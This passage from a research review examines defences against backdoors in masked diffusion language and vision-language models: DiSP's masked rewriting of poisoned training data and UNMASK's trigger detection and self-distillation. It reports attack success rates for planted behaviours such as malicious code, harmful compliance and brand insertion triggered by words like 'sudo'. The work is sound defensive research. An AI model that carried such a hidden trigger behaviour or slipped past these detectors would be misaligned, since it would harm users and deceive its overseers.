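The second was to have another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, paraphrase the prompt. The attack success rate fell from 100 to 94.9 percent. The share of clean answers that passed fell from 82.8 to 66.4 percent, and their average grade fell from 4.32 to either 4.00 or 3.96. Cao and colleagues used an emoji as the trigger in this test, and in their published example it is still there after paraphrasing. The attack probably kept working because the paraphrasing model usually copied the emoji. Telling the model to drop symbols that add nothing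 to the request might have worked better.

Cao and colleagues also tested clean fine-tuning by taking the small model they had trained on WikiText-103 with 2.5 percent poison and training it on clean text for up to 75,000 more updates. They conclude that ShadowMask is more persistent than ordinary poisoning, but they give no success rates in their discussion of the test.

A harsher version of clean fine-tuning replaces the hidden tokens of clean text with the trigger and requires the model to restore the original words. This should be a much stronger defence than ordinary clean fine-tuning because it would train the model to produce normal text when the trigger is present. A defender could only use it after finding the trigger.

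### Rewriting the poisoned data with masks

Wan and colleagues' defence, DiSP (Diffusion Self-Purification), uses masking to counter backdoors. It is meant for someone who has fine-tuned a vision-language model on data they don't fully trust. The defender has the whole training set and controls the training, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or what it does. DiSP needs no clean data or second model.

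The defence relies on a masked diffusion model's ability to work with gaps in its input. Training masks only words in the response, but Wan and colleagues found that LLaDA-V also tolerates having some of its visual tokens replaced with the mask vector. With 45 percent of these tokens masked, it kept about 90 percent of its MMMU score. Masking the right tokens in a triggered image largely removed the planted behaviour, and the model described the picture normally.

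To choose which tokens to mask, DiSP estimates how much masking each one would change the model's predictions at the first step, when the whole response is still masked and a backdoored model is already confident in the planted text. The score for visual token *i* is

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F\,J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

$\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token's vector and the mask vector. The matrix $J_i$ converts a small change in the token's vector into changes in the network's raw scores for each word in its vocabulary. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly those changes affect the predicted probabilities. The value of $s_i$ is large when masking the token would favour some likely words over others. It is zero if masking would raise every word's raw score by the same amount, because the probabilities would stay the same.

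The formula is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a whole vector is not a small change, but DiSP only needs to rank the tokens. An exact calculation would require a separate pass through the network for every visual token, or 980 passes per picture for LaViDa. DiSP instead estimates all the scores together from a limited number of random probes, each taking one backward pass.

DiSP then masks the highest-scoring 30 percent of tokens for LLaDA-V and 50 percent for LaViDa, and has the compromised model write a new response to every training example. If the masks cover the trigger, the new response to a poisoned picture is ordinary. DiSP then retrains the compromised model on the unmasked pictures with the new responses. The retraining took a tenth as many epochs as planting the backdoor.

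A defender could also mask part of the image every time the model answers a question, but the model would then always work from an incomplete image. Rewriting the training data avoids this problem because the repaired model receives the whole image.

### Why deleting the poison was not enough

Wan and colleagues compared DiSP with three simpler defences. *Random removal* drops 20 percent of the training examples. *Pruning* sets the smallest 30 percent of the model's weights to zero. *Perfect filtering* removes every poisoned example and retrains on the rest. No real filter is that accurate, so they used it as an upper limit on what filtering can do. The table shows the attack success rates.

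| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | Random removal | Pruning | Perfect filtering | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | Refusal | 98.5% | 100% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaDA-V | Inserted tag | 92.5% | 91.5% | 15.0% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| LLaDA-V | Dog becomes boat | 94.5% | 91.5% | 39.0% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| LaViDa | Refusal | 93.5% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| LaViDa | Inserted tag | 93.5% | 93.0% | 83.0% | 0% | 0% |
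| LaViDa | Dog becomes boat | 90.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

With DiSP, the planted behaviour appeared on 9 of 1,200 triggered images across the six models, compared with 1,125 without a defence. The repaired models' MMMU scores were at most 0.3 points below the backdoored models' scores, and LaViDa gained almost two points in the refusal case. DiSP also cut the success rate to 0.5 percent or less for the three other triggers on LLaDA-V, including the picture blended faintly into the whole photo.

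Perfect filtering still left success rates of 74.5 to 95 percent on LLaDA-V. The retraining must have started from the compromised weights, because fine-tuning the original public model only on clean data never produced the planted behaviours. Perfect filtering therefore amounts to clean fine-tuning of a compromised model, and it fails for the same reason as it did with BadDLM. With the triggered pictures removed, no training example penalises the model for refusing when it receives one. DiSP keeps those pictures and pairs them with normal responses, so the retraining teaches the model to respond normally to the trigger.

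Filtering worked better on LaViDa than on LLaDA-V, perhaps because LLaDA-V generated the clean responses. Retraining on them would have changed LaViDa's weights more than LLaDA-V's, which would have changed very little, and the larger change may have disrupted the backdoor. Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference, and this explanation is untested.

The baseline is also less of an upper limit than it seems, because a defender who could identify every poisoned example would do better to discard the compromised model and fine-tune the original one again. DiSP is useful because it doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples. Filters designed for autoregressive models don't transfer easily. For example, BYE, the filter on which Wan and colleagues based this baseline, looks for unusual attention patterns during left-to-right generation.

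The choice of tokens to mask was essential. When Wan and colleagues let the compromised model rewrite the data without any masking, the attack's success rate after retraining was at least 88 percent for all three behaviours, as one would expect, because the model writes the attacker's responses again. The rate was also at least 88 percent when they masked the same share of tokens at random. If the black square affects four visual tokens, for example, random masking at 30 percent hides all four less than 1 percent of the time, so almost all the poisoned responses would stay poisoned.

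DiSP kept the success rate of the insertion attack below 3 percent as the poisoned share of the data rose from 10 to 50 percent. Wan and colleagues suggest that poisoning more pictures also gives DiSP more triggered pictures to pair with normal responses. With 10 percent poisoned, pruning did almost as well, but the table shows how much its results vary between models and behaviours.

Wan and colleagues trained only the projector, so all these backdoors were in that part of the model. Whether DiSP can remove a backdoor from the language model's weights remains open. DiSP also needs images that contain the trigger, which someone who fine-tuned on a poisoned dataset has but someone who downloaded a backdoored model usually doesn't.

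### Finding the trigger in a prompt

Wang and colleagues designed their defence, UNMASK, for people who use a model that somebody else trained. The defender needs access to the model's predictions and weights, plus a few dozen clean prompts, but no training data. UNMASK checks each incoming prompt for a word that strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

The first part of the score is the influence measure that Wang and colleagues also used to follow triggers through generation. UNMASK calculates it for each prompt token, at the first step only:

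$$\text{Infl}(x^i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{K}_i}D\left(p^{\,j}\,\|\,p^{\,j}_{-i}\right)$$

Here $p^{\,j}$ is the predicted distribution at response position *j* with the full prompt, $p^{\,j}_{-i}$ is the prediction with token *i* masked, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average covers only the *K* = 5 positions that change most, because a trigger may affect just a few words of a long answer.

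Influence alone is a poor test, because ordinary words also need to affect the answer. In a request for running shoes, "shoes" matters a great deal. The second part of the score therefore measures how independent a token is of its context:

$$\text{Ind}(x^i)=\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}$$

The model assigns the token probability $c_i$ when only that token is masked, and $m_i$ when the entire prompt is masked. The token's probability is $c_i$ if it belongs to the sentence and $m_i$ if someone inserted it without regard to the sentence. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability that someone inserted it is $m_i/(m_i+c_i)$.

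The suspicion score is the product of the two parts. Take the prompt "sudo Kindly write a function that adds two numbers", and suppose the model gives these values:

| Token | Influence | $c_i$ | $m_i$ | Independence | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | 4.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Kindly | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| adds | 1.2 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.024 |

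"Kindly" is fairly unexpected but hardly affects the program. "Adds" affects it a lot but fits the sentence well. Only "sudo" scores high on both measures. With a threshold of 0.1, UNMASK would flag the prompt and identify "sudo" as the suspected trigger.

A masked diffusion model can calculate $c_i$ directly because it learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, so both attackers and defenders can use masking. An autoregressive model predicts a word only from those before it, so it has no equally simple way to calculate $c_i$.

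### How well UNMASK detects triggers

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models: the eight released BadDLM models, and eight ShadowMask backdoors in each of LLaDA, Dream, MMaDA-8B and LLaDA2.0-mini. They ran each model on 100 prompts, both with and without the trigger. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of the clean prompts, UNMASK detected 99.3 percent of the triggered ones on average. The lowest rate was 95 percent, for the brand-name backdoor in Dream. UNMASK also identified the right token in 94 to 100 percent of cases.

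The best of seven existing defences adapted for comparison detected 54.8 percent. It measures how improbable the prompt's tokens are on average, so it can miss a single strange word in a long prompt and flag harmless prompts about unusual subjects.

ConfGuard, a detector designed for autoregressive models, looks for long runs of tokens to which the model assigns a probability close to 1. It detected no more than 7 percent of triggered prompts for any of the BadDLM backdoors. With confidence-based decoding, even a clean answer from a diffusion model can contain such runs.

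Both parts of UNMASK's score, influence and independence, contribute to detection. With influence alone, UNMASK would have detected only 5 percent of triggered prompts for the brand-name backdoor in LLaDA, and 2 percent for harmful compliance. With independence alone, it would have detected 66 percent for the ShadowMask backdoors in LLaDA, compared with 99 percent for the two multiplied together.

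For BadDLM, however, independence alone was enough to detect every triggered prompt for three of the four backdoors in LLaDA, probably because "sudo" looks out of place in front of an ordinary request. All the triggers in the main tests were rare words, an emoji or "sudo", added to prompts that made sense without them. Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the detector, and detection stayed close to its usual level in most of these tests.

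A 5 percent false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains a trigger. Out of 100,000 prompts, UNMASK would flag about 99 of the 100 triggered ones and about 5,000 clean ones, so only about one in fifty flagged prompts would contain a trigger. Refusing all flagged prompts would annoy many users. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the published tests have too few clean prompts to show how many triggers it would miss.

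A single flag also doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. UNMASK sets its threshold from the model's own scores on clean prompts, so it flags some prompts on any model. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 5.2 to 7.6 percent. The same odd word appearing in many flagged prompts would be better evidence, especially if the answers change in the same way each time. UNMASK can't detect the backdoor until the attacker uses the trigger.

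The check is fairly quick for short prompts. It runs one version of the prompt for each token, plus two more, through a single step. For coding requests of about 67 tokens, this took 0.95 seconds with LLaDA, compared with 5.9 seconds to generate a 128-token answer. But the number of versions grows with the prompt. Above 126 tokens, the check needs more than 128 versions, which is more than the number of steps needed to generate the answer. If the prompt includes a long document, the check could easily take longer than generating the answer.

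### Teaching the model to ignore the trigger

Once UNMASK has found a trigger, it removes the backdoor by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, is the backdoored model with its weights frozen. The student starts out identical. The teacher receives a clean prompt *u*, while the student receives both *u* and $u^{+}$, the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Training minimises

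$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j}D\left(T^{j}(u)\,\|\,S^{j}(u^{+})\right)+\sum_{j}D\left(T^{j}(u)\,\|\,S^{j}(u)\right)$$

where $T^{j}$ and $S^{j}$ are the teacher's and the student's first-step predictions at response position *j*. The first sum makes the student respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. The second keeps its answers to clean prompts the same.

A backdoored model can serve as the teacher because it behaves normally without the trigger. DiSP also relies on this, but it masks the trigger to get normal responses from the backdoored model, while UNMASK leaves the trigger out of the prompt.

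The training used 512 prompts from Alpaca, without answers, and 600 updates to LoRA matrices. The table shows the attack success rate and the average grade (from 1 to 5) for answers to clean prompts, before and after removal.

| Backdoor | LLaDA, success | LLaDA, grade | Dream, success | Dream, grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 100% → 0% | 2.84 → 2.76 | 97% → 0% | 3.44 → 3.49 |
| Harmful compliance | 89% → 5% | 3.88 → 4.14 | 87% → 4% | 3.46 → 3.39 |
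| Hostile tone | 88% → 0% | 3.98 → 3.90 | 99% → 0% | 3.65 → 3.65 |
| Brand name | 96% → 0% | 3.37 → 3.40 | 92% → 1% | 3.76 → 3.38 |
| ShadowMask, mean of eight | 99% → 0% | 4.20 → 4.25 | 99% → 0% | 3.87 → 3.93 |

The results for MMaDA-8B and LLaDA2.0-mini were similar, with success rates of 0 percent after removal. BEEAR did far worse on the same four BadDLM behaviours in LLaDA, but it worked without the trigger, so the comparison mostly shows how much finding the trigger first helps.

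The average grade across all groups fell only from 3.57 to 3.56, but the grade for the brand-name backdoor in Dream fell by 0.38 points, the largest change in either direction. Someone using that model for shopping advice might notice the difference.

After the repair, LLaDA complied with only 5 percent of harmful prompts containing the trigger, which is oddly low. A student that perfectly copied the teacher would have complied with about 18 percent, the teacher's rate without the trigger. The retraining may have made the model more likely to refuse in general. Its compliance rate without the trigger after the repair would show whether this happened, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

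They also don't report whether the repaired models still understand the trigger word in its normal sense. A model trained to ignore "sudo" might give worse answers to questions about the command. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem with image generators. If an attack makes the word "dog" produce a zebra, a defence that simply erases this link can also damage the model's normal concept of a dog. They describe an earlier defence that uses a teacher and a student much as UNMASK does, and note that such methods depend on finding the right trigger.

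### Each defence covers a different attack

Wan and colleagues tested DiSP only on ordinary data poisoning with image triggers, and Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK only on altered-masking attacks with text triggers. There are reasons to doubt that either defence would work in the other setting without changes.

On a text-only model, DiSP would have to mask a large share of the prompt's words. LLaDA-V still works with almost half of its visual tokens masked because images contain so much repeated information, but removing words from text does much more damage. When Cao and colleagues deleted 10 percent of a prompt at random, many answers became useless. DiSP also chooses tokens by influence alone, and influence alone failed to find the trigger of the brand-name backdoor. Cao and colleagues considered DiSP as a baseline but rejected it as inapplicable to models that take only text.

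UNMASK's independence measure does not work on images. It uses the probability that the model assigns to a word, but visual tokens are vectors with no fixed vocabulary, so the model assigns them no probabilities. The influence measure would still work, but it would require one pass for each of the hundreds or thousands of visual tokens in a picture.

Neither defence has covered text models backdoored by ordinary data poisoning. UNMASK could be applied to one unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. But every backdoor in its main tests worked at least 87 percent of the time, and one that works on half of triggered prompts may influence the first predictions less and so be harder to detect. Zhai and colleagues' plain fine-tuning baselines would be a good test, as would the preference-trained ones, which worked more often.

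Both defences need access to the model's weights, so users of a hosted system such as Mercury have to rely on the provider to run them. *Backdoor Sentinel* offers a partial solution for image generators. The provider can give an outside auditor the noise that the model predicts at each step, without revealing the weights. The auditor then checks for sudden jumps between steps, which triggered prompts cause. Masked diffusion language models predict words instead of noise, so an auditor would need a different signal, perhaps the predicted probabilities at each step.

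As of early December 2026, UNMASK appears to be the only published defence built for text-only diffusion models, and no other group seems to have reproduced the results of UNMASK or DiSP. New defences for autoregressive models continue to appear. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), for example, reports results on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pruning removed some backdoors from LLaDA-V and almost none from LaViDa, so new pruning defences would need their own tests on diffusion models.
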